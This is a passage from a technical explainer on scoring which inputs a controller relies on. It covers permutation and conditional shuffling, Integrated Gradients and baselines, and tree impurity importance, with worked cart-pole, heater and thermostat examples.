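Shuffling can pair readings that never occur together. In the eight cart-pole steps, the pole is always turning left at 0.29 rad/s when the cart is moving right at 0.20 m/s. A shuffle can combine that cart velocity with a pole turning right at 0.29 rad/s. The hand-written rule still works in such states, but a trained model has seen no data from them, so its output may be close to arbitrary.

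Hooker and Mentch argue that this makes permutation importance unreliable for flexible models with correlated inputs. They published a revised version of the argument with Zhou in 2021. They simulated an output that was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs had a coefficient of 1, the sixth had 0, and the others had 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 observations. When the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them in the order of their coefficients for all three kinds of model. When the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, it still gave the right order for the linear models, but for the forests and networks it ranked that pair above the other inputs with a coefficient of 1, and often above the input with 1.2.

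A simpler simulation shows why. The output is the first input plus noise, and the second input is irrelevant but strongly correlated with the first. Nearly all the data have both inputs low or both high, so the region where the first is low and the second is high is almost empty. A tree's output there is the average of the training points in the same leaf. In some trees those points have a low first input, while in others they have a high second input and therefore a high first input too. Shuffling the second input moves points into this region and changes the forest's output, so an irrelevant input gets a positive score. The outputs of 100 neural networks trained on such data varied widely in the empty regions, which also inflated the scores.

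Hooker and Mentch varied the number of observations from 100 to 5,000 and found that in large samples the bias disappeared when the correlation was weak but only shrank when it was strong. An engineer with a fast simulator therefore can't count on removing the bias by recording more episodes of normal operation, because those episodes leave the same regions empty.

If a claim is about sensor faults, the unfamiliar input combinations that permutation creates belong in the test. A broken sensor also produces combinations that the controller has never encountered, and the controller's response to them, however arbitrary, determines what happens next. These combinations are misleading if the engineer wants to know which inputs guide the controller in normal operation.

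### Conditional and restricted shuffling

Conditional permutation draws an input's new value from those that are plausible given the other inputs. One way is to predict the input from the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the states, and add them back to the predictions. Hooker and Mentch also consider retraining the model after removing or shuffling the input. In their simulations, these alternatives all ranked the inputs in much the same order. Fisher and colleagues object that retraining compares two models, so it does not measure how much either relies on the input. Retraining a controller without a sensor's input shows whether a new controller could manage without that sensor.

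Conditional scores can also mislead, by understating how much a controller relies on an input. In the eight cart-pole steps, if angular velocity may be swapped only between steps with the same cart velocity, only 2 of the 16 possible swaps change the push, and the score falls from 57% to 12.5%. The rule depends on angular velocity as much as before, but cart velocity almost determines it in these steps, so the plausible replacements are nearly the same as the original values. A conditional score measures how much the controller depends on information that the other inputs lack, so two identical sensors would both score zero.

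This affects which scores should count as correct in the ten-input simulation. Hooker and Mentch judge ordinary shuffling against the coefficients, but their recommended alternatives don't reproduce the coefficients' order either, because they lower the scores of correlated inputs. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues repeated the simulation in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) and took the conditional score of the true formula as correct. For the first two inputs, that score falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, which puts them below an input with half their coefficient. Ordinary shuffling inflated the correlated pair's scores only in the forest. In their neural network, the scores stayed close to those for independent inputs. The network fitted the data almost perfectly, which may be why it extrapolated better than the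 networks in the earlier paper.

Borgonovo and colleagues propose a restricted shuffle that keeps the new values within the recorded range. They convert each input's values to ranks and then to the matching points on a bell curve. On this scale, they predict each input from the others, shuffle the prediction errors and convert the results back to the original scale. They also tested knockoffs, synthetic copies of the inputs that imitate the correlations between them.

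On the Boston Housing dataset, which has 506 records and 13 inputs, the restriction greatly changed the scores for a linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs. Under ordinary shuffling, the share of land zoned for large plots had the highest score, about 220, which is more than twice the variance of the house prices (84). The restricted shuffle reduced the score to 0.72, and knockoffs reduced it to 54. This regression could go so wrong when the plain linear models in the simulation did not because the products can become very large when two inputs take values that never occur together.

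The paper reports that extrapolation had little impact on the neural network and the random forest trained on the same data. For the network, access to highways and the property-tax rate ranked highest with or without the restriction, but the highway score was about four times as high under ordinary shuffling. Redundancy alone could account for that gap, because in the ten-input simulation the true formula's score fell to a fifth of its value when the inputs became correlated, with no model error involved. Output values are better evidence of extrapolation. The regression's predictions spread far beyond the normal range after an ordinary shuffle, and an engineer can check whether a controller's torques do the same.

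mlr-org's *Feature Importance Methods for Global Explanations* (2026) describes a package that includes conditional permutation. Such methods should be used carefully on controllers, because feedback can link inputs in ways that they miss. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that their shuffle preserves the relationships between inputs if those relationships follow a bell-curve pattern once each input is on the new scale, but their proof does not cover other patterns. A pole that swings regularly from side to side does not fit this pattern. Its angular velocity is zero at the ends of the swing and greatest in the middle, where the pole moves left as often as right. If a controller's only inputs are the pole's angle and angular velocity, the best prediction of angular velocity from the angle is always zero, so the prediction error is the angular velocity itself. Shuffling the errors is then the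 same as ordinary shuffling, and it still produces poles that are far from vertical and turning at full speed.

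## How does Integrated Gradients score inputs, and when does it mislead?

Integrated Gradients explains one decision of a neural network at a time. It takes the difference between the network's output for that decision and its output at the baseline, and divides that difference among the inputs. Standard software computes the required gradients automatically.

### Adding up slopes along a line

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients to correct a fault in plain gradients. A gradient is zero wherever the output has levelled off, even if a large change in the input would change the output. Outputs often level off in control because actuators have limits, such as a motor's maximum torque or a valve's fully open position.

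Suppose a controller's action is *u* = clip(2*x*₁ + *x*₂, −1, 1), where "clip" limits the value to between −1 and 1. In the state (2, 1), the sum is 5, so the action is 1. Small changes to either input leave the action at 1, so the plain gradient is zero for both.

Integrated Gradients starts at a baseline *x*′ and moves in a straight line to the actual state *x*. If *F* is the network's output and *α* is the fraction of the line covered so far, the attribution to input *i* is

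IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] d*α*.

Each input's attribution is the average slope along the line, multiplied by the distance the input moves. With a baseline of (0, 0), the sum inside the clip is 5*α*, which reaches the limit one fifth of the way along. The slopes are 2 and 1 up to that point and zero afterwards, so they average 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying by the distances moved, 2 and 1, gives attributions of 0.8 and 0.2.

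The attributions add up to 1, the difference between the action in the actual state and the action at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds because each small step along the line changes the output by the sum of the inputs' separate contributions, and the method adds up each input's contributions over all the steps.

A computer replaces the integral with an average over *m* evenly spaced points, the last of which is the actual state. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to roughly *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), and using more points if they don't. For the clipped controller, four points all fall in the flat region, so both attributions are zero and the check fails. Twelve points give a total of 0.83, 52 give 0.96,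 and 302 give 0.99. Errors in two attributions can cancel out in the total, so it also helps to double the number of points and see whether the individual attributions change.

Although *x*₁ has an attribution of 0.8, the action stays at 1 if *x*₁ alone returns to zero, because the sum is still 1. The action also stays at 1 if *x*₂ alone returns to zero. Either input is enough to saturate the actuator, so the attributions divide the inputs' combined effect and don't measure how far the action would fall without one of them.

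### Which output to explain

A controller's final action is often unsuitable for Integrated Gradients. If the choice is between a left push and a right push, the action jumps at a boundary and is constant on either side, where its gradient is therefore zero. The engineer has to explain a number that the controller computes before it chooses. For the hand-written cart-pole rule, this number is *θ* + 0.027*ω*, which is positive for a right push. At step 4 of the first table, with an upright, motionless pole as the baseline, the angle contributes −0.0059 and the angular velocity contributes +0.0078, so the sum is positive and the rule pushes right.

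Many networks estimate a return for each action and take the action with the highest estimate. Explaining only that estimate can mislead in the same way as the earlier cart-pole ranking by estimated return. Suppose the estimates are 5*p* + *a* for a right push and 5*p* − *a* for a left push, with *p* = 1 and *a* = 0.5 in the current state. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients scores *p* at 5 and *a* at 0.5 for the right push's estimate, but *p* has no effect on the choice. For the difference between the two estimates, the method scores *p* at 0 and *a* at 1.

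Other networks output a probability for each action, calculated from unbounded scores called logits. The difference between two logits is more convenient than a probability for explaining why the policy preferred one action to another. Probabilities level off near 0 and 1, much as a clipped action does. In a neutral state with two actions, the logit difference is also zero, while each probability is 0.5. If the policy samples its action from these probabilities, explaining the sampled action can give different attributions on two visits to the same state. For a continuous action such as a torque, explaining the mean of the policy's distribution avoids this problem.

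The network may also pass the action through a squashing function that keeps it within the actuator's limits. In the clipped example, the attributions before clipping are 4 and 1, which give the same 80% and 20% shares as before. The shares can change if the controller is nonlinear. Suppose the unclipped action is *x*₁ + *x*₂², the state is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Before clipping at 1, each input gets an attribution of 1. After clipping, *x*₁ gets 0.62 and *x*₂ gets 0.38, because the squared term grows slowly at first and has added less when the action saturates. Attributions computed after clipping explain what the actuator does, while those computed before clipping also count effort that the actuator cannot deliver.

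A controller with several actuators has a separate set of attributions for each one. Summing the outputs before computing attributions can hide an input. If a robot's left wheel runs at *speed* + *turn* and its right wheel at *speed* − *turn*, the turn command cancels out of the sum and gets zero attribution, even though it alone determines the steering.

### Choosing the baseline

Integrated Gradients always gives a score of zero to an input that equals its baseline value, because it multiplies the output's average slope with respect to that input by the input's difference from its baseline. It can therefore miss a controller's dependence on a constant setpoint. Suppose a heater's power is half the difference between the setpoint and the measured temperature. If the setpoint is 20 °C and the room is at 18 °C, the power is 1. If the baseline setpoint is also 20 °C, the setpoint scores zero,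 even though changing it would change the power.

| Baseline | Power at baseline | Attribution to setpoint | Attribution to measured temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 0 °C | 0 | +10 | −9 |
| Both at 15 °C | 0 | +2.5 | −1.5 |
| Both at 20 °C | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Visited states: setpoint always 20 °C, temperature averaging 19 °C | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

Every row satisfies completeness and is calculated correctly. The first row explains why the heater is on now when it would be off with everything at 0 °C. The third explains why it is on when it would be off in a room at its setpoint, which is probably what an operator wants to know. But to learn how the controller responds to its setpoint, the engineer needs a baseline with a different setpoint.

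Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero and represents a complete absence of signal. A zero output alone is not enough. For example, the clipped controller also outputs zero at (2, −4), but from that baseline the second input gets the whole attribution of 1 and the first gets nothing.

An all-zero baseline is common. Rengasamy, Rothwell and Figueredo (2020), in *Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems*, use one for regression so that the baseline prediction is neutral. But a network's layers usually add constants, so its output at zero may be far from neutral. The meaning of zero also depends on how the software prepares the inputs. Zero is the average state if the software subtracts each input's average before training. Otherwise, it may be a pressure or temperature that the plant never reaches.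 The choice of units doesn't matter, because *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that stretching or shifting an input leaves the attributions unchanged as long as the model and the baseline change to match.

The mean of the visited states is a baseline closer to normal operation, but it can be a state that never occurs. If a vehicle passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, its mean position is inside the obstacle. An equilibrium, a state the system stays in unless disturbed, is often the most natural baseline for control. For cart-pole, this is an upright, motionless pole. For a hovering drone, the action at equilibrium is the thrust that holds the drone up, so the attributions explain departures from that thrust.

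Expected gradients uses many baselines instead of one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that credits the method to Erion and colleagues, give the formula

EGᵢ(*x*) = average of (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ,

where each term in the average uses a baseline *x*′ drawn at random from the data and a random *α* between 0 and 1. For a controller, the data would be its visited states. The attributions then add up to the current output minus the average baseline output, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows for random baselines in general.

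For a linear controller, expected gradients gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients with the mean state as the baseline, but for a nonlinear controller it may not. Suppose a crane brakes with a force equal to the square of its load's sway, and every visited state has a sway of either −1 or 1. With the mean sway of zero as the baseline, the sway's attribution is 1. Expected gradients gives it zero, because the force is the same in all the visited states. The method attributes only the difference between an action and the controller's usual action, so the sway gets no credit for a force that the controller always applies.

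Sarpong and Commey point out that the straight line from a baseline to the current state can pass through regions without training data, where the model extrapolates and its gradients are unreliable. Averaging over baselines does not prevent this. The problem is smaller for a swinging pole with an upright baseline, since the points in between are mostly smaller versions of the same swing. It is worse for on/off inputs. Between 0 and 1, a lander's leg sensor takes values such as 0.5, which the network has never received. And with a baseline of 0, the sensor gets no attribution while the craft is in the air, even if the network keeps the engine on because the leg has not touched down.

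### From single decisions to a ranking

Engineers usually rank inputs for the whole policy by averaging the absolute attributions over many visited states, because signed values cancel when a controller acts in both directions. In the eight cart-pole steps, the signed attributions to the pole's angle and angular velocity average about −0.0001 and −0.00003, while their absolute values average 0.0029 and 0.0039.

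With expected gradients, signed attributions cancel exactly if the baselines come from the same visited states as the decisions. Swapping a state with its baseline reverses the line between them, which flips the sign of each input's attribution without changing its size. Every input's signed average is therefore zero, as with Beechey and colleagues' behaviour scores.

Averages of absolute attributions no longer add up to a difference in output, and their shares are not directly comparable with those of the other measures. For the torque 3*a* + *b*, with both inputs evenly spread between 0 and 1 and a baseline at their means, the absolute attributions average 0.75 and 0.25, so *a* has a 75% share, compared with 90% under Gini importance and permutation importance. Averaging the squared attributions instead would also give 90% here. The ranking is the same in each case, but an engineer who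 compares percentages could mistake a difference caused by the choice of average for a disagreement between the methods.

These averages give a low score to an input that good control holds nearly constant if the baseline is close to that value. Gini importance and permutation importance also score such inputs low. The averages also understate inputs that matter only rarely, such as the bicycle's roll angular velocity, so it helps to report the largest attributions as well.

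### A controller for cloud servers

*Towards understanding of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents used in Cloud Resource Management* (Małota, Koperek and Funika, 2023) applied Integrated Gradients to simulated controllers that rent virtual machines. The controllers received seven inputs: the share of machines in use, two measures each of processor and memory load, and two measures of how long jobs were waiting. They could add or remove a small, medium or large machine, or do nothing. The reward was the negative of the sum of the rental cost and a penalty for delays.

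Some of the networks estimated a return for each action, and for these Integrated Gradients explained the estimate for the chosen action. For networks that output probabilities, it explained the action that the policy had sampled. The inputs were ranked by their average absolute attributions over hundreds of decisions. One estimate-based network relied mainly on average processor load, the share of machines in use and the 90th percentile of processor load. A probability-based network with memory of past steps relied mainly on the share of machines in use. Both networks had the same task and inputs, so the difference comes from how they were built and trained.

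The attributions were also used to look for mistakes. In one state, the estimate-based network removed a large machine even though processors were busy, jobs were waiting and few machines were in use. Processor load had the largest attributions, which suggests that it influenced the bad decision. But the attributions explain the estimated return of removing a machine, not its advantage over the other six actions. High processor load might have raised or lowered all seven estimates.

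In another state, a probability-based network removed a large machine when nearly all the machines were in use and the other inputs were close to zero. The share of machines in use got most of the positive attribution, and the authors considered the decision appropriate. They do not state their baseline. If it was zero, inputs near zero would have received almost no attribution, so we could learn little about the network from this result. For example, an empty job queue is a good reason to remove a machine, but it would get no attribution with a zero baseline.

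As a test, they retrained the network with memory without one low-ranked input, a measure of recent waiting time. The new controller performed about as well as the old one and had nearly identical attributions. This result supports dropping that input from the design, but, like any test that involves retraining, it is weak evidence about the original controller.

### The argument from axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method by the properties it satisfies, because they could not find an experiment that distinguished a faulty explanation from a faulty model. One of these properties is completeness. The method also gives zero to an input that has no effect on the function, and gives the same attributions for two networks that compute the same function. For a weighted sum of two networks, the attributions are the same weighted sum of each network's attributions.

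A family of methods satisfies these four properties, each taking a different path from the baseline to the state. For the clipped controller, moving *x*₁ and *x*₂ one at a time gives the whole attribution to whichever moves first. The paper proves that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives other sets of properties that uniquely identify Integrated Gradients.

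Integrated Gradients is unique only among methods that use a single path. Shapley values average over several paths, changing the inputs one at a time in every possible order. They satisfy the same properties but can give different answers. For the clipped controller, they give each input 0.5, while Integrated Gradients gives 0.8 and 0.2. In a similar case, the output is the smaller of two inputs with values 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this case, concede that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective.

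Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that requiring completeness, linearity and zero scores for unused inputs is too restrictive. They prove that when the model is smooth and close to linear, any method with these properties gives each input a score close to its gradient times its distance from the baseline. This seems more reassuring than worrying for a controller operating near an equilibrium, where the gradient is accurate. Their bound on the approximation error grows with the model's curvature, so it provides little information about a controller that saturates sharply.

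### What an attribution cannot establish

Suppose two steering controllers have only one input, the car's distance from the centre of its lane. The first turns the wheel by 0.5 per metre. The second turns it more as the distance grows, reaching 0.8 at 0.6 m, then less, falling to 0.5 at 1 m. If the car is 1 m off centre and the baseline is zero, completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 for both, even though the first controller would steer harder and the second would steer less if the car drifted slightly further out.

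*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalises this example. Suppose an engineer wants to know which of two ways a model responds, such as whether its output rises or falls, as one input varies within a chosen range around its current value. The paper's theorem applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. Linear means that in a model made of separate terms, each input's attribution depends only on its own term.

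The theorem also requires that the input can vary beyond the chosen range and that at least some of the baseline lies outside it. The set of models the engineer considers possible must be rich enough to combine either response inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition. Under these conditions, no test based on the attribution alone can guarantee better results than random guessing, because any attribution is shared by one possible model with the first response and another with the second.

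A positive attribution therefore does not mean raising the input would raise the output, and a zero attribution does not mean the controller ignores the input. The plain gradient does show how the output responds to sufficiently small changes in the input. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the problem extends beyond contrived models. For functions of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x* with a random coefficient *a*, and baselines in a certain range, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign for the local slope in 25% to 50% of cases. In their experiments on real datasets, Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on almost every task, while plain gradients sometimes did much better.

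The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model in a rich set, but an engineer usually has one particular controller. If that controller is known to be nearly linear around its operating point, the attributions do show which way it responds. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows that even plain gradients are uninformative about a model that could be any differentiable function, but become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small. An explanation verified across a whole neighbourhood, not just at one point, can also be informative. A limit on the slopes alone is not enough to make Integrated Gradients reliable, because Bilodeau and colleagues' proof still holds under that limit.

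*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions can also fail for very simple functions when inputs are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of inputs. It also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for not suggesting a way forward, which seems unfair because they recommend changing the input directly and rerunning the model. In their example with ten inputs and a limit on how steep the model can be, about 20,000 runs detect a relevant response more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. For a cart-pole network with 4,600 parameters, that many runs take very little computing time.

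Correlated inputs also make attributions hard to compare between networks. Suppose two sensors, *a* and *b*, always give the same reading. A network that computes 5*a* − 4*b* takes the same actions as one that computes *a*. At a reading of 1 and a baseline of zero, the first network's attributions are 5 and −4, and the second's are 1 and 0. Both are correct, because the networks would respond differently if one sensor failed. But training the same design twice could produce either network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims to prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are collinear, meaning they carry overlapping information. It proposes averaging attributions over many trained networks. The averaged scores are more stable, but they no longer describe the one controller in service.

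### Why the method fails on decision trees

A decision tree's output is constant within each leaf and jumps at the thresholds, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist. Integrated Gradients therefore gives every input a score of zero, however many points the calculation uses. These scores fail the completeness check whenever the tree's output differs between the state and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues' proof of completeness requires a continuous function, which rules out trees. A forest has more and smaller jumps than a single tree, but its gradient is also zero between them.

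The idea can be extended to trees by following the same straight line and crediting each jump in the output to the input whose threshold the line crosses. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if *x*₁ is at least 1. Otherwise it outputs 0.5 if *x*₂ is at least 0.4, and 0 if not. On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), *x*₂ crosses its threshold first and raises the output to 0.5, then *x*₁ raises it to 1. Each input gets 0.5, and completeness holds. However, if the threshold on *x*₂ were 0.6, *x*₁ would cross first and get the full 1. The attributions depend heavily on the order of the crossings, and the rule doesn't define how to split the credit when two inputs cross their thresholds at the same point.

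Changing the inputs one at a time, in every order, and averaging the results avoids both problems and does not require gradients. In this example, *x*₁ gets 0.75 and *x*₂ gets 0.25 with either threshold. These are Shapley values, which TreeSHAP computes exactly for trees and forests without going through every order. Like Integrated Gradients, Shapley values satisfy completeness, and they can use the same baselines. But the two methods change the inputs along different paths, so a tree explained with TreeSHAP and a network explained with Integrated Gradients could get different attributions even if they computed almost the same function. The clipped controller, for example, got 0.5 and 0.5 from one method and 0.8 and 0.2 from the other.

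Taimeskhanov and Garreau use another approach that suits trees. They first define attributions for a single rectangular box with a constant output, then build up a model from such boxes. Each leaf of a tree is one of these boxes. Under one natural definition, an input's score is the model's average output when that input keeps its current value and the others vary evenly over their ranges. These scores need no gradient or baseline, but they do not satisfy completeness, so their sizes are not comparable with those of Integrated Gradients.

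## Do the three measures agree on a controller whose rule is known?

The three measures rank inputs alike for some simple controllers, but they can disagree completely when one input copies or closely follows another. Controllers with a short formula are useful for showing this because the correct answer is usually unknown for trained networks. *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations* (2023) notes that an input's relevance has no true value to check against, and uses three attribution methods as a cross-check.

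Designing the training data does not guarantee which inputs a network will use. In *AttributionLab* (2023), a network was meant to learn from objects at the centre and the edge of a picture, but it reached 100% training accuracy using only those at the edge. To know which inputs a controller uses, an engineer has to set the rule in the controller itself.

### Scores for three rules

The scores in the table are calculated from the definitions, not taken from published results. They assume unlimited data and normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and, unless stated otherwise, variance 1. Permutation importance is the mean squared change in the policy's action. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) also scores permutation importance by the change in a policy's own actions. The impurity scores come from trees trained on the policy's actions, and the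 Integrated Gradients (IG) scores are mean absolute attributions from a baseline of zero.

| Rule | Input | Permutation | Impurity | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, independent inputs | *x*₁ | 18 | 9 | 2.39 |
| | *x*₂ | 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| *u* = *x*₁, where *x*₂ is an exact copy of *x*₁ | *x*₁ | 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| | *x*₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| *u* = 10(*x*₁ − *x*₂), where *x*₁ follows *x*₂ closely | *x*₁ | 202 | 1 in total; the division depends on the tree | 8.02 |
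| | *x*₂ | 200 | | 7.98 |
| The same rule with the difference *d* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ as an input | *d* | 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| | *x*₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The same order with different shares

For *u* = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, all three measures rank *x*₁ first. Its share is 90% under permutation importance and Gini importance, and 75% under Integrated Gradients, the same as in the earlier torque example.

Shuffling *x*₁ changes the action by three times the difference between two independent draws of *x*₁. That difference has variance 2, so the mean squared change is 9 × 2 = 18. For *x*₂, the mean squared change is 1 × 2 = 2. More generally, *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) proves that if a rule is a sum of separate terms, one per input, each input's permutation importance is twice the variance of its term, even if the inputs are correlated.

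With a large enough tree, the impurity scores approach the variances themselves, 9 and 1. These values are idealised, because Scornet proved this result for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and only assumed that it extends to other distributions. The first split, at *x*₁ = 0, removes 57% of the action's variance. The next two splits are also on *x*₁, so a tree with four leaves gives *x*₂ a score of zero, even though the policy uses *x*₂ in every decision. The tree starts to split on *x*₂ only when its slices of *x*₁ are so narrow that cutting them again would remove less variance than a split on *x*₂.

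Integrated Gradients attributes 3*x*₁ to the first input and *x*₂ to the second in each state. The average absolute value of a normally distributed variable with mean zero is about 0.80 times its standard deviation, so the two inputs score 2.39 and 0.80. Tripling a coefficient triples this score but multiplies the Gini and permutation scores by nine.

The measures can rank inputs differently even when the inputs are independent. Suppose a controller computes *u* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, where *x*₁ is always 1 or −1, and *x*₂ is an emergency correction that is 0 in 90% of states and 5 or −5 in the rest. Permutation importance is 2 for *x*₁ and 5 for *x*₂, and the impurity scores are 1 and 2.5. Integrated Gradients gives 1 and 0.5, which reverses the ranking. The first two measures use squared differences, which give much more weight to rare, large effects. The choice between the two rankings therefore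 depends on whether the engineer cares more about everyday decisions or emergencies.

As before, the ranking also depends on how much each input varies. *CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) quotes a cart-pole rule that pushes right if 3*θ* + *ω* is positive, where *θ* is the pole's angle in radians and *ω* its angular velocity. In the eight steps of the first table, 3*θ* stays within ±0.018, while *ω* reaches 0.29. Angular velocity would therefore dominate all three scores in those states, despite its smaller coefficient.

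### A copy that the policy never reads

In the second rule, two sensors always give the same reading, and the policy uses only one of them. Permutation importance and Integrated Gradients give the unused sensor a score of zero if the engineer applies them to the policy itself. A forest trained on the policy's actions cannot identify the unused sensor, because the two sensors' readings are identical in the recordings.

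If the forest considers one randomly chosen input at each split, two copies of the same sensor each get about half the credit. Louppe derives this in *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) for inputs with a limited set of values, unlimited data and completely random choices of input, and warns that the chapter is exploratory. If every split considers all the inputs, the copies always tie. Their combined score is the same as a single sensor's, and the software's tie-breaking rule determines which copy gets it.

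More copies dilute the score further. In Louppe's seven-segment display example, the lower-left segment had been the most important input, but after he added five or more copies of it, its score was the lowest of all.

Copies can also change the scores of other inputs. Suppose a valve opens when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. Each switch gets 50% of the importance. If the forest also receives a copy of the first switch, Louppe's formulas give 17% to that switch, 17% to its copy and 67% to the second switch. The first switch and its copy together get a third of the importance, down from the half the switch had alone, although the valve's rule has not changed. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) also points out that a copy does not simply divide the original score in two.

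Replacing the forest's impurity scores with permutation scores does not reveal which sensor the policy reads. In the simplest case, half of the trees use only *x*₁ and half use only *x*₂, so the forest computes (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2. Shuffling either input gives a score of 0.5, whereas the policy itself scores 2 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂. Breiman's original procedure, which shuffles the inputs of each tree separately and averages the increases in error, would give 1 for both. In a real forest, trees mix the two inputs and the numbers differ, but the copy that the policy does not use still gets a positive score.

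Near-copies have a similar effect. *Random Forests* (2008) added up to 20 near-copies of an important input to simulated data. The highest permutation score in the correlated group was then about a third of the input's original score.

Gregorutti and colleagues calculated how correlation between inputs can change their permutation importance ranking. Suppose two inputs each have a correlation of 0.6 with the action, and a third, independent input has a correlation of 0.4. If the first two have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the best linear predictor of the action splits its weight between them. Their formulas then give a permutation score of 0.22 for each of the first two inputs and 0.32 for the third, so the input least correlated with the action ranks first.

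*Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) proposes removing all inputs correlated with the one being scored. This should stop the dilution, but if two sensors are exact copies, both would get the full score, including the one the policy never reads. Only a test on the policy itself can show which sensor it reads.

### A controller that acts on a small difference

The third rule is *u* = 10(*x*₁ − *x*₂). Suppose *x*₁ is a room's measured temperature and *x*₂ is its target temperature, both relative to their average. The system cools when *u* is positive and heats when it is negative. The target changes often, with a standard deviation of 1 °C, but the temperature stays close to it, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.1 °C. The action therefore has a variance of only 1 and an average absolute value of 0.8.

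Permutation importance is 202 for the temperature and 200 for the target, about 200 times the variance of the action. A shuffled temperature comes from a moment when the target was different, so the controller acts on an average gap of about 1.1 °C instead of 0.08 °C. The scores are correct for this formula, but they describe states that good control prevents. For a trained network, they would also depend on how the network extrapolates. If the actuator is limited to the range from −3 to 3, both scores fall to about 9.

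Shuffling the two inputs together gives a group score of only 2, much lower than their individual scores, as in the earlier example of a target and a measurement.

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero attributes about 8 to each input, ten times the average size of the action. Most of each attribution reflects a large effect on the action that the other input cancels, as with the heater and its baseline of 0 °C.

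Other baselines give all the credit to one input. Suppose the temperature is 1.1 and the target is 1, so the action is 1. If the baseline sets both to 1, only the temperature differs from it, so the temperature gets the full attribution. If the baseline sets both to 1.1, the target gets it instead. Both baselines describe a room at its target, where the controller does nothing. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used a baseline of zero for game-playing policies and acknowledged that zero was not meaningful there.

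Decision trees have a different problem with this rule, which is finding a useful first split. The target alone gives no information about the action, because the error is independent of the target. The temperature alone explains about 1% of the action's variance, and the best first split explains only about 0.6%. With 1,000 recorded states, a split on an irrelevant input could explain about as much by chance.

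A tree has to split on both inputs many times to represent the rule. Within a temperature slice 0.35 °C wide, the target explains about half of the variance. Covering the usual range takes about a dozen such slices, and the splits that create them reduce the variance by almost nothing.

As with other correlated inputs, only the combined impurity score is fixed, here at 1, and how it is divided between the temperature and the target depends on the tree. A tree that splits the temperature finely before using the target gives the temperature 1% of the credit and the target 99%. A tree that starts with the target gives all the credit to the temperature. The input that the tree splits on first therefore gets almost none of the credit, whereas it gets most of the credit in Scornet's example, where the rule adds two correlated inputs.

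### Using the error as an input

All three difficulties disappear if the engineer describes the state by the error *d* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and the target *x*₂, so that the rule becomes *u* = 10*d*. Each measure then assigns all the importance to *d*, and the permutation score falls from about 200 to 2. A single split at *d* = 0 removes 64% of the action's variance, about a hundred times as much as the best first split with the original inputs.

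The engineer can score an existing network this way by calculating the temperature as *x*₂ + *d* and feeding it to the network together with *x*₂. Shuffling *d* then moves the temperature to another realistic distance from the target. The natural baseline for Integrated Gradients is *d* = 0 with the target at its current value.

The choice of the other input still matters if the policy depends on more than the error. For example, the rule *u* = 10(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + *x*₂ can be written as 10*d* + *x*₂, using the error *d* and the target *x*₂, or as 9*d* + *x*₁, using the error and the temperature *x*₁. The credit that doesn't go to the error goes to the target in the first case and the temperature in the second, although the policy is the same.

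Differences of this kind are common inputs in game-playing policies. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the most important input to a 16-node tree policy for Pong was the vertical distance between the player's paddle and the ball. Without that input, a tree that tests one number at a time would have to approximate the distance from the two positions, as in the temperature example.

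### Imitations of a hand-written lunar lander

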